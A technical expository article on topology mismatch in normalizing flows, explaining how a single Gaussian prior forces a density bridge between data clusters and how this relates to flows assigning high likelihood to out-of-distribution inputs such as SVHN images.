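# Topology mismatch between a Gaussian prior and clustered data in invertible generative models

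## How an invertible model assigns likelihood

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to a set of examples, from which a computer can draw new ones. A normalizing flow, or flow, is a generative model that uses a smooth, reversible map to turn a simple distribution, nearly always a single standard Gaussian, into the distribution of the data. The Gaussian has one cluster of probability, but data often have several. Pictures of trousers and sneakers, for example, plausibly form two clusters with almost nothing between them. Topology mismatch is a difference in the number of pieces or holes between the region where the simple distribution has most of its probability and the region where the data lie. It matters because the map can bend and stretch the Gaussian but not tear it, and because flows are well documented to often give high likelihood to inputs unlike anything in their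 training data. How far the map's inability to tear the Gaussian explains these high likelihoods depends on how flows compute likelihood.

### The change of variables

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard construction. To produce a sample, the computer draws a point z from the Gaussian in the latent space and applies the map to get a point x in the data space. The Gaussian is called the latent prior, or simply the prior. Papamakarios and colleagues prefer "base distribution" because x fully determines z, so z is not really latent, but much of the work on unfamiliar inputs keeps the word "prior".

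The map must be invertible, and both the map and its inverse must be differentiable. One consequence is that z and x have the same number of coordinates, so a flow cannot compress an image into a short code. The other is an exact formula for the density of the model at any input. Let f be the inverse map, from data to latent space, so that z = f(x). Then

log p(x) = log prior(z) + log |det J(x)|

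where J(x) is the Jacobian of f at x, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes the volume of a tiny neighbourhood around x. The second summand is the volume term. It is there because the map moves probability around without creating or destroying any: a small neighbourhood of z and its image around x hold the same amount, so if the image is larger, the probability in it is spread more thinly.

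In a one-dimensional example, z is a standard Gaussian and x = 2z. The density of z at 0 is 0.399, and the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 holds about 8% of the probability. Doubling maps that interval to the one from −0.2 to 0.2, which holds the same probability but is twice as wide, so the density of x at 0 is half as large, or 0.199. In the formula, f(x) = x/2 has derivative 1/2, so the volume term is log(1/2), or −0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms).

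A map that stretches unevenly changes the log density by different amounts at different points. For example, x = z + z³ does not stretch at z = 0 but stretches fourfold at z = 1, which maps to x = 2. The log density at x = 2 is 1.89 nats below the log density at x = 0. The prior accounts for 0.5 nats of that difference and the volume term for the other 1.39. The volume term can become very large with images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and a map that doubles all of them lowers the log density by about 2,130 nats.

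### Three families of flow

Computing the determinant of a general Jacobian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coordinates, which is impractical for images. The main families of flow differ in how they avoid this computation. A coupling flow splits the vector into two halves, copies one, and scales and shifts the other by amounts that a neural network computes from the copied half. The Jacobian is then triangular, so the volume term is the sum of the log scales. Mixing the coordinates between layers allows every coordinate to change. The much-studied image models RealNVP and Glow are coupling flows.

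A residual flow adds a correction to its input. The correction must have a Lipschitz constant below 1, which means that the corrections for two different inputs are always closer together than the inputs themselves. This condition guarantees that the flow has an inverse, which a computer can find by repeated substitution. The volume term equals an infinite series, which the computer estimates by random sampling.

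In a continuous flow, a neural network assigns a velocity to every point at every moment, and the map moves each point along these velocities for a fixed time. Running time backwards inverts the map. The volume term is minus the integral, along the point's path, of the velocity field's divergence, which is the relative rate at which a small volume around the point expands.

### Density and probability

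Likelihood in this literature means the model's density at an input, not the probability of drawing that input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability. Suppose a distribution on the line has density 100 on an interval of length 0.0001 and density 0.1 on an interval of length 9.9. Inputs in the first interval have a thousand times the likelihood of those in the second, but only 1% of samples fall in the first. Even for a plain Gaussian in high dimensions, nearly all samples fall in a "typical set" far from the point of highest density.

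Density also depends on units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 raises the log density of every 32-by-32 colour image by about 17,000 nats, even though the model is otherwise equivalent. Densities are therefore comparable only between inputs in the same units. Papers on images therefore often report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of coordinates. Lower values mean higher likelihood.

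Training adjusts the map to raise the average log density of the training examples. Most implementations leave the prior fixed, because training that could also tune its variance might flatten it towards a uniform distribution. Training includes no unfamiliar inputs, but because the total probability is one, it seemed natural to expect that raising the density on the training data would lower it everywhere else. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using fitted densities to detect novel inputs by setting a threshold and distrusting any input whose density falls below it. Inputs that do not come from the training distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

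### Pieces, holes and a rubber sheet

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability. If a distribution is uniform over two separate discs in the plane, its support is those two discs. The support of a Gaussian in the plane is the entire plane, because its density falls with distance from the centre but never reaches zero. The same is true of a mixture of two Gaussians, however far apart their centres are. "The data have two pieces" can therefore mean that the support has two pieces or, more loosely, that most of the probability lies in two separate regions, and the two meanings have quite different consequences.

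For the sets that matter here, a set is connected if a continuous path within it can join any two of its points. The nonzero real numbers are not connected, because every continuous path from −1 to 1 passes through 0. Papamakarios and colleagues describe a similar case in the design of flows. A layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix is invertible only if the matrix's determinant is not zero. Any continuous path from a matrix with a positive determinant to one with a negative determinant passes through a matrix with determinant zero, so the invertible matrices form two "islands". A continuous parametrisation in which every setting is invertible can therefore cover only one island, which the designer has to choose at the outset.

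A homeomorphism is a continuous invertible map whose inverse is also continuous. It acts like stretching a rubber sheet with a solid disc of ink on it. Stretching can turn the disc into an ellipse, a crescent, or a dumb-bell with an arbitrarily thin and pale bar. It cannot turn the disc into two separate discs, which would take a cut, or into a ring, which would take a puncture. Homeomorphisms likewise preserve the number of pieces and holes in a set. Every flow is a homeomorphism, because differentiable maps are continuous. When a flow stretches one lump of probability over two clusters, a strip of probability remains across the gap, like the bar of the dumb-bell, and this strip is called a bridge.

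### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The model assigned higher likelihood to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View that was not in its training data, than to CIFAR-10 images. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, it scored 3.386 on the CIFAR-10 training images, 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Over 3,072 coordinates, the gap between the last two figures is roughly 2,300 nats in favour of the house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reached 2.057 on SVHN test images, not far below the 2.389 from the model trained on CIFAR-10.

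The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few outliers could not explain the result. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, also assigned higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST, at 1.833 bits per dimension, than to its own test set, at 2.958. The effect was not symmetric, since the SVHN model did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. The inputs with the highest likelihood were images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

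When Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihood into its two summands, the prior term was slightly lower for the house numbers than for the photographs, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. Differences in the volume term are not necessary for the failure, however, because a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input still assigned the house numbers higher likelihood. The failure also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one after another and has no Gaussian prior, so a mismatched prior cannot be the only cause.

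These figures are eight years old, but recent papers still find the same problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.0256 for a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. AUROC here is the probability that a random OOD input gets a lower likelihood than a random input from the training distribution, and 0.5 is chance. The house number therefore had the higher likelihood in about 97 pairs out of 100. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports 0.105 for a continuous flow with modern training and 0.980 with the two data sets swapped, the same asymmetry as in the older figures.

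The fault also occurs with data other than images. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in speech synthesis models. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports it in recordings of brain activity, where the model assigned the highest likelihood to the segments that the researchers had distorted, and in effect smoothed, the most.

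### The claim about the prior

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, traced part of the problem to topology. They treated the model as a topology-preserving map between the typical sets of the prior and the data, and argued that if the data form clusters and the prior has one peak, the mapped distribution "will inevitably have undesirable high likelihood areas". They proposed using a prior with several separate peaks. To illustrate, they trained a coupling flow in the plane on two Gaussian clusters centred at −3.5 and 3.5 on the horizontal axis, and tested it on points packed tightly around the midpoint. With a one-Gaussian prior, the mean log-likelihood was −3.25 for the data and −4.87 for the midpoint points. With a two-Gaussian prior, the mean for the midpoint points fell to −40.11. The log density of the true mixture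 at the midpoint is about −13.7, so the one-Gaussian model was about nine nats too high there and the two-Gaussian model about 26 too low.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Kamoi and Kobayashi make a weaker claim than "inevitably" suggests. They write that with a one-peaked prior, one "cannot eliminate the possibility" that OOD inputs land in the high-likelihood region or the typical set of the prior. They also grant that changing the prior cannot solve the problem alone, since the prior supplies only part of the likelihood. A connected distribution stretched over two clusters must leave a bridge of density in the gap, but this might be a trace of density, a definite share of the probability, or a likelihood as high as that of the data. The volume term can make the bridge's density very low wherever the map stretches hard enough. It is also unclear what "high" should be measured against, since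 the gap points in the toy example were still about five times less dense than typical data. Even if a bridge does explain high likelihood between two clusters in the plane, it remains to be shown that images of house numbers lie on a bridge between photographs of animals and vehicles.

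## What a continuous invertible map cannot do

The claim that a flow must leave a bridge between clusters rests on the fact that a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, preserves the number of connected pieces of a set. Here, a set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it. Let S be a connected set and f a continuous map. For any two points a and b in S, f maps a path from a to b onto a continuous path from f(a) to f(b) inside the image of S, so the image is connected too. If a set has several pieces, f therefore sends each of them into a single piece of the image. When f also has a continuous inverse, the same argument applied to the inverse shows that two pieces of the original set cannot land in the same piece of the image, so the number of pieces stays the same.

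No homeomorphism turns a solid disc, or the whole plane, into a ring. In either set, every closed loop can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the set. A homeomorphism carries the shrinking loop along with it, so every loop in the image can shrink as well. But a loop that goes once around a ring's hole cannot shrink to a point within the ring. The number of times a loop winds around the hole is a whole number, so it stays constant as the loop deforms continuously within the ring, and shrinking to a point would require it to change from 1 to 0.

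The statements above are about sets, but a flow transforms distributions. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2020) show in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that a continuous map f carries the support of the prior onto the support of the model, except possibly for boundary points. If z is in the prior's support, every neighbourhood of f(z) contains the image of a neighbourhood of z, so it has positive probability under the model. A point at a positive distance from the image of the prior's support has a neighbourhood with zero probability. A flow whose prior is uniform on one disc therefore cannot be exactly uniform on two separate discs or on a ring.

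### When both supports are the whole space

The usual prior is a Gaussian, though, and its support is the whole space. If the data come from a mixture of two Gaussians, their support is also the whole space. Each support has one piece and no holes, so the argument about discs does not apply. Baruah (2025) makes this point about the same pair of distributions in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, calling the topology "not a strict obstruction".

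An exact map always exists in this setting, and Papamakarios and colleagues show how to build one. Their construction replaces the first coordinate of a data point with the probability that a random data point has a smaller first coordinate. It replaces the second with the corresponding probability among data points that share the same first coordinate, and so on. The resulting points are uniformly distributed in a cube. The same construction maps the Gaussian to the same uniform distribution, so following the Gaussian's map with the inverse of the data's map turns the Gaussian into the data distribution. Both steps are smooth and invertible as long as the two densities are positive everywhere and the conditional probabilities vary smoothly, which is true of Gaussians and their mixtures. For such data, the word "inevitably" in Kamoi and Kobayashi's claim is, strictly speaking, wrong.

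### The exact map in one dimension

What the exact map has to do is another matter. Let the prior be a standard Gaussian on the line, with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ, so that Φ(z) is the probability of a draw below z. Let the data be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −m and m, with density p and cumulative distribution function F. The increasing map that turns the first distribution into the second is

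T(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z))

It sends each percentile of the prior to the same percentile of the data, and the median, 0, to the midpoint between the clusters, also 0. Since T must conserve probability, its slope at z is the ratio of the two densities, φ(z)/p(T(z)). At the midpoint each component of the mixture contributes half of φ(m), so p(0) = φ(m) and the slope there is

φ(0)/φ(m) = exp(m²/2)

This is 90 for m = 3, about 3,000 for m = 4, and about 66 million for m = 6. The volume term at the midpoint is therefore −m²/2, which lowers the log density there by exactly the right amount.

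Nearly all of this stretching happens in a tiny part of the latent space. With m = 6, the exact map T stretches the latent interval from −0.001 to 0.001 to the data interval from about −2.8 to 2.8, so it is almost discontinuous at zero. At z = 0.67, which T sends to the centre of the right-hand cluster, the slope is only 1.6.

A cleverer map would not help, as Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove. Their argument does not mention pieces or holes. Among all the ways to cut a Gaussian into two halves of equal probability, a flat cut through the centre has the least probability along it, 0.399 per unit of thickness. (This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.) The cut halfway between two unit-variance clusters has much less, 0.399 × exp(−m²/2) per unit of thickness. A map with Lipschitz constant L can thin out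 the probability along a cut by a factor of L at most, so L must be at least exp(m²/2). For two equally likely round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ whose centres are a distance D apart, the general bound is

L ≥ σ exp(D²/8σ²)

This holds in any number of dimensions, whether or not the map is invertible. Clusters of unequal size make the task only a little easier. With a 90–10 split at m = 4, the bound falls from about 3,000 to about 1,300. If the clusters are strictly disconnected, a cut between them carries no probability, so no finite L is enough.

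Whether an exact smooth map exists depends on whether the gap between clusters is empty or only nearly empty, and a finite data set cannot reliably distinguish the two. With m = 6, a random data point falls within distance 1 of the midpoint about three times in ten million, so a training set of 50,000 examples has roughly one chance in 70 of containing such a point. Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais (2023) argue in *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* that a flow fitted to samples therefore faces the mismatch even where the true support is connected. They trained a coupling flow on "two moons", a pair of interlocking crescents in the plane, and mapped its log density back to the latent space. A sharp boundary of low density divided the Gaussian into two regions, one for each crescent, much as T divides it around zero.

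### The theorem for approximate maps

A trained flow is never exact, so the more useful result is about approximation. Cornish and colleagues state theirs in terms of the bi-Lipschitz constant of a map f, the smallest number M ≥ 1 such that

‖z − z′‖/M ≤ ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ M ‖z − z′‖

for every pair of latent points z and z′. It bounds squeezing as well as stretching, so doubling and halving both have the constant 2. If f sends two different points to the same place, no finite M will do and the constant is infinite.

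Their Theorem 2.1 applies when the supports of the prior and the target are not homeomorphic. In that case, if a sequence of maps transforms the prior into distributions that converge weakly to the target, the bi-Lipschitz constants of the maps tend to infinity.

The theorem requires only that the maps be measurable, a technical condition which ensures that probabilities of the outputs are well defined, and it allows the latent and data spaces to have different dimensions. It therefore also covers generative adversarial networks, whose generators need not be invertible. Weak convergence means that the average of any bounded continuous function over the model's samples approaches its average over the target. This condition is lenient enough that a distribution concentrated at the single point 1/n converges weakly to one concentrated at 0, although the two never overlap. A sequence of models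 can also converge weakly to two separate discs while every model has a bridge between them, provided that the probability in the bridge shrinks to zero. The lenience makes the theorem stronger, because the usual measures of misfit in training (the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences and the Wasserstein distance) can go to zero only if weak convergence holds, so changing the training objective does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

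The theorem also applies to some targets with only one cluster. For example, a Gaussian prior is supported on the whole line, which is not homeomorphic to the closed interval from 0 to 1, so the theorem covers a target that is uniform on that interval. The standard normal distribution function Φ maps a standard Gaussian prior exactly to this target. Its slope never exceeds 0.4 but tends to zero in the tails, so its inverse stretches without limit. A huge bi-Lipschitz constant is therefore not in itself a sign of clusters. Clusters specifically require stretching from latent space to data, which is the direction that Salmona and colleagues bound. Coeurdoux and colleagues offer a version of the theorem for this direction alone, but their formal statement assumes only that the two supports differ. The example of Φ shows that this assumption is too weak. The statement needs a disconnected target,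 which is how they describe it in their introduction.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the maps come ever closer to the target while their constants stay below some fixed M.

1. The maps cannot run off to infinity. Their outputs approach a fixed distribution, so each map sends at least one point of some fixed bounded region to a bounded place, and limited stretching keeps the other points near it.
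2. Since no map stretches by more than M, nearby points stay near each other at the same rate for all the maps. A classical result, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, then guarantees a subsequence that settles down to a limiting map.
3. Both inequalities in the definition survive the passage to the limit. The limiting map thus squeezes by at most M as well, so it cannot glue distinct points together, and it is a homeomorphism onto its image.
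4. The limiting map turns the prior into exactly the target. The two supports are then homeomorphic, contrary to the assumption.

The full-support objection still applies to the theorem alone, since a Gaussian and a Gaussian mixture have homeomorphic supports. Corollary 2.2 of Cornish and colleagues answers it by comparing the target with a fixed reference distribution whose support is not homeomorphic to the prior's. Closeness can be measured with any metric that corresponds to weak convergence. If the target is within ε of the reference distribution and the model is within ε of the target, the bi-Lipschitz constant of the model's map is at least M(ε), a function that grows without limit as ε goes to zero.

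For the mixture with m = 6, a suitable reference distribution is the same mixture with everything more than five standard deviations from the nearer centre cut away. Its support is two separate intervals, from −11 to −1 and from 1 to 11, but the cut removes less than one millionth of the probability. By the triangle inequality, a model close to the full mixture is also close to the cut version. The theorem rules out coming arbitrarily close to the cut version with only moderate stretching. The tails of the full mixture therefore make little practical difference, even though they allow an exact map in theory.

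However, the proof gives no way to compute M(ε), so for a particular data set and tolerance, one cannot tell from the corollary alone whether the required constant is 5 or 5 million. Salmona and colleagues give an explicit bound for two Gaussian clusters, but they describe extending it to more clusters with different shapes as technically difficult, and nobody has such a bound for photographs.

### Residual flows

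Among the main families of flow, the theorem applies most directly to residual flows, because they explicitly limit stretching by requiring the correction in each layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, a fixed number below 1. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) gives a separate limit for each direction. With L layers, the map from data to latent space stretches by at most (1 + κ)ᴸ, and the map from latent space to data by at most 1/(1 − κ)ᴸ. The bi-Lipschitz constant cannot exceed the larger of the two. A residual flow of fixed depth and fixed κ therefore cannot approximate a target with disconnected support arbitrarily well, however long it is trained.

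Cornish and colleagues illustrated this with two data sets in the plane whose supports are not homeomorphic to the Gaussian's. They fitted residual flows with κ = 0.9 and either 10 or 100 layers. Their plots show the 10-layer flows leaking probability outside the data's support, and the 100-layer flows leaking less. The average log-likelihood of test points rose from −1.501 to −1.419 nats on one data set and from −2.357 to −2.287 on the other. These gains are small compared with the change in the plots because test points lie inside the clusters, so a leak lowers their likelihood only by taking probability away from the clusters.

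Cornish and colleagues attribute the leak to the small bi-Lipschitz constant of the shallow flow. The formal limit cannot be the whole explanation. At κ = 0.9 each layer may stretch by up to a factor of 10 towards the data, so ten layers may stretch by up to 10 billion, far more than the 66 million that the exact map needs for clusters twelve standard deviations apart. To reach the limit, every layer would have to stretch by the maximum factor in the same place and the same direction. The 100-layer flow also has about ten times as many parameters, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this advantage from that of the looser limit. It seems safest to read the pictures as showing how much the trained flows stretch in practice, which is evidently much less than the limit permits.

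Both ways of loosening the limit have drawbacks. Adding layers takes more computing time. On POWER, one of the tabular datasets that Cornish and colleagues also used, the 10-layer flow finished training in about a day, while they stopped the 100-layer flow after ten days, before it had converged. Moving κ closer to 1 worsens the random estimate of the volume term. For one-dimensional data, they prove that the estimate can have infinite variance once κ² exceeds 1 − p, where p is the chance of stopping after each term of the infinite series. Their experiments used p = 0.5, which puts the threshold at κ ≈ 0.71. A smaller p avoids the problem but requires computing more terms. They propose instead replacing the single invertible map with a continuously indexed family of such maps.

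Tuning the width of the Gaussian does not help much. Vérine and colleagues point out that multiplying the prior's standard deviation by a constant is equivalent to rescaling the map, which relaxes the limit in one direction and tightens it by the same factor in the other.

### Stretching and rounding error

Most coupling flows have no overall limit on stretching, so the theorem does not prevent them from fitting separated clusters arbitrarily closely. In practice they still fall short. When Baruah trained a RealNVP on an equal mixture of two Gaussians in the plane with centres 12 units apart, a thin bridge remained between the two clusters. A flow that stretched enough would run into the limits of computer arithmetic.

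A flow is invertible in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the numbers it stores. Mapping a computed latent point back to data space can multiply its error by as much as the Lipschitz constant of the latent-to-data map, which has to be steep between clusters. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 with errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the one-dimensional example with m = 6, a latent error of that size at the midpoint moves the reconstructed point by about 0.7, an amplification of more than ten million.

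Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied how often this sort of failure occurs. They call an inverse exploding when its stretching can become arbitrarily large, and a flow numerically non-invertible when rounding errors ruin the reconstruction. The choice of layer matters a great deal. An additive coupling layer shifts coordinates without scaling them, and its stretching has a fixed upper bound in both directions. An affine coupling layer also scales them, and its stretching has no bound over the whole space because the inverse divides by a scale factor that can be close to zero.

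To test this on images, they took a Glow and a residual flow that others had trained on CIFAR-10, mapped images to latent space and back, and compared the results with the originals. Glow returned infinite values for every image of random noise, 37% of texture images, 25% of photographs of places, and 39% of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of many kinds of object. The residual flow never did, though its typical reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 was larger, at 0.029 against 0.00006 for Glow. Where reconstruction fails, the change-of-variables formula no longer applies, and the computed likelihood means little. But Glow reconstructed the SVHN house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 images, so numerical error is unlikely to explain the high likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues found for SVHN.

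Not all of these failures come from topology. Glow broke down on noise, far from any gap between clusters of photographs, and its unbounded affine layers are enough to explain this. The connection to topology is clearer in a second experiment, on a two-dimensional checkerboard whose density jumps at the edges of the squares. The reconstruction errors formed a faint grid along these jumps, and the affine flows also had much larger errors outside the board.

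Capping how much a flow can stretch its input is the obvious way to prevent exploding inverses, but Cornish and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a tighter cap leaves fewer distributions the flow can approximate closely. This is proved as a general statement about all possible targets, but how much a cap worsens the fit on real images is less clear. When Behrmann and colleagues restricted the scaling factors in the affine layers to between 0.5 and 1, the flow became stable on its own samples and scored 3.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.51 for the unrestricted version (lower is better). Purely additive layers, which are more stable still, scored 3.55. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the restricted affine layers have no bound on stretching that holds everywhere, but on this data set allowing unrestricted stretching did not measurably improve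 the fit.

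## What is forced between the clusters: some density, some mass or high likelihood

A trained flow can stretch space only by a limited amount, so if its prior is a single Gaussian and its data lie in separate clusters, a bridge of nonzero density remains between the clusters. Further assumptions about the map determine whether that density must be more than tiny.

### The premises of the argument

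Kamoi and Kobayashi assume that the data form clusters that are far apart. They consider this reasonable for Fashion-MNIST, which contains shirts, shoes and bags. The assumption is much less certain for photographs. Salmona and colleagues call it an open problem whether natural images form separate modes, and suggest that the good results of some Gaussian-based generators on photographs of faces may mean that those data have only one mode.

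Their next assumption is that the model is a continuous invertible map. This is true of a flow but only roughly true of a variational autoencoder (VAE), the other kind of model they studied. A VAE has an encoder, which turns each image into a small cloud of latent points, and a decoder, which turns each latent point into probabilities for the pixel values. Their Fashion-MNIST VAE had 50 latent coordinates and 784 pixels per image, so the decoder could not be a one-to-one map onto all possible images. The decoder is still continuous, which is enough for a bridge between clusters, but the change-of-variables formula does not give a VAE's likelihood.

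The remaining premises are that the prior has one peak and that the map carries the prior's typical set, where nearly all its samples fall, onto the data's typical set. Taken literally, the four premises contradict one another. In two or more dimensions, the typical set of a Gaussian is connected but that of well-separated clusters is not, so no continuous map carries the first onto the second. Some of the prior's typical set must therefore land between the clusters, which is the basis for the word "inevitably" in the paper.

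The paper's more cautious wording, that unfamiliar inputs might land in the typical set or the high-likelihood region of the prior, concerns only the latent space. The likelihood also includes the volume term. For example, the exact map for two unit-variance clusters at −6 and 6 sends the midpoint between them to the peak of the prior, but a volume term of −18 nats lowers the likelihood there to the correct value.

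### Some density

A flow with a Gaussian prior has positive density everywhere in the data space, because neither the prior density nor the Jacobian determinant that multiplies it is ever zero. The same is true of a flow with a mixture prior or one fitted to a single cluster, so positive density between clusters is not evidence of topology mismatch.

The statement is more informative when the prior is uniform on a disc. The model then maps the disc to a connected set, which must cross any curve that separates the clusters. But the density at the crossing could be arbitrarily small, and the argument doesn't determine where the crossing is. In the plane, the bridge between the clusters can go around the midpoint of the gap, and with image data it has vastly more possible routes.

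### A definite share of the probability

A limit on how much the latent-to-data map can stretch distances forces a minimum amount of probability into the gap between clusters. Suppose the nearest points of two clusters A and B are a distance D apart, the model gives each cluster probability p, and the map has Lipschitz constant L. Let A′ and B′ be the sets of latent points that the map sends into A and B. Latent points less than D/L apart have images less than D apart, so every point of A′ is at least D/L from every point of B′. Adding to A′ all latent points closer to it than D/L therefore gives a set that does not overlap B′. Since B′ has probability p under the prior, this enlarged set has probability at most 1 − p.

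The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a lower limit for the same probability. Among all sets of probability p, the one that gains least from such an enlargement is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. A half-space of probability p ends at Φ⁻¹(p), measured along the direction perpendicular to the cut, and the enlargement moves its edge by D/L. Hence

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + D/L) ≤ 1 − p

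Because 1 − p equals Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)), this simplifies to Φ⁻¹(p) ≤ −D/2L. Each cluster can thus have probability at most 1 − Φ(D/2L), and the remainder lies outside both:

probability in the gap ≥ 2Φ(D/2L) − 1

For D = 10, the gap holds at least 38% of the probability at L = 10, 4.0% at L = 100 and 0.4% at L = 1,000. Once L is much larger than D, the bound is close to 0.4 × D/L, so halving this minimum requires doubling L. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a one-dimensional map with slope L across the gap and smaller slopes elsewhere attains it exactly. The bound holds in any number of dimensions, even if the map is not invertible.

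The minimum depends on how the model divides probability between the clusters. At D = 10 and L = 100, it falls from 4.0% for an equal split to about 1.8% for a 90–10 split. A model that drops one cluster needs no bridge. Salmona and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on two clusters and restricted its generator to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The GAN concentrated on one cluster.

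Two published bounds use the same inequality. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) bounds the precision of a GAN, the share of its samples that fall within the support of the data. For two equal clusters, the samples that miss the support are those in the gap. The paper's formula multiplies the width of the latent strip, D/L, by the Gaussian density at its edge. The bound derived above integrates the density across the strip, so it is slightly stronger.

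Salmona and colleagues give a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data assign to any event. For two equal clusters, the bound is Φ(D/2L) − 1/2, half the minimum mass in the gap. The bound must also hold for models that drop a cluster, which have no bridge and a total variation distance of 1/2. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tight.

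| L (with D = 10) | Minimum probability in the gap | Same quantity from Tanielian and colleagues | Minimum total variation from Salmona and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 36% | 19% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Hagemann and Neumayer (2020), in *Stabilizing Invertible Neural Networks Using Mixture Models*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a flow's latent-to-data map grows without limit as the probability between the clusters and the error of the fit both shrink.

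Trained networks can come close to the minimum mass between clusters. Salmona and colleagues trained VAEs and GANs on 50,000 draws from two unit-variance Gaussians centred at −m and m. They compared the share of generated samples between −m/2 and m/2 with the least that each network's Lipschitz constant allowed. Both were at the limit, which suggests that training had arranged the stretching about as well as possible, but that there was too little of it in total. The VAE had the smaller Lipschitz constant and visibly filled the gap. The GAN stretched more and left the gap emptier, but lost parts of the clusters.

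More clusters mean more probability between them. The same reasoning applies to M equal clusters, each at least D from the others, and gives a minimum of

1 − M Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) − D/2L)

At D = 10 and L = 100, this is 4.0% for two clusters, 8.5% for ten and about 16% for a thousand. Tanielian and colleagues prove a related result. If the model keeps covering a fixed share of the clusters, its precision tends to zero as the number of clusters grows. Their proof requires an extra assumption about how the clusters divide the latent space. In their experiments in the plane, a GAN trained on 25 clusters spaced 27 units apart had a precision close to zero.

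They also looked for the bridge in images by ranking a GAN's samples by how much the generator stretched the latent space at each one. The samples with the most stretching included digits that could be a 0 or a 6 and shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the 20% with the most stretching raised the measured precision from 91.2% to 93.3% on MNIST and from 86.3% to 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST. Some generated images therefore seem to lie between clusters, but a GAN provides no likelihood to check whether they are also likely.

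### High likelihood when the volume term is constant

A bridge can contain very little probability and still have a high density if it is thin enough. Flows with a constant volume term always have such a bridge. One example is NICE, an early coupling flow whose layers shift coordinates without scaling them. In such a flow, an input's log-likelihood is the log prior density of its latent point plus a constant. The inputs whose likelihood exceeds a given threshold are therefore exactly the image of a ball around the origin in latent space, so the high-likelihood region is in one piece at every threshold.

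Mapping the straight line between any two latent points back to data space gives an explicit, continuous path between the corresponding data points. No point on the line is farther from the origin than the farther of its two ends, so the prior density never falls below its value at that end. Because the volume term is constant, the likelihood along the path never falls below that of the less likely data point. For example, a continuous series of pictures connects a picture of trousers to a picture of a sneaker, and every picture in it is at least as likely under the model as the less likely of those two.

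Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, prove that a flow with a constant volume term has exactly as many modes as its prior, where they define a mode as a local peak or plateau of the density. Their proof uses the fact that a smooth invertible map sends the neighbourhood of a peak to a neighbourhood of its image, and that multiplying every density by the same constant does not change which points have higher density than their neighbours. In their example with two clusters in the plane, a trained volume-preserving flow joined the clusters by a thin bridge of high density, while a flow whose volume term could vary did not.

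The path theorem sets no minimum for the probability on the bridge. In two or more dimensions, a constant-volume flow can stretch part of the latent ball lengthwise while squeezing it sideways by the same factor. This produces a filament whose density stays high while its width and probability shrink towards zero. If the flow also has a limited Lipschitz constant, the minimum from the isoperimetric inequality applies.

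Constant-volume flows also have a defect unrelated to clusters. Draxler and colleagues show that these flows cannot fit every distribution, even if allowed to cut the space into pieces and rearrange them. Their counterexample is a single block of constant density with sloping edges, and they prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to any constant-volume flow with a Gaussian prior is at least 0.0058. A poor fit by a constant-volume flow is therefore not in itself evidence of topology mismatch.

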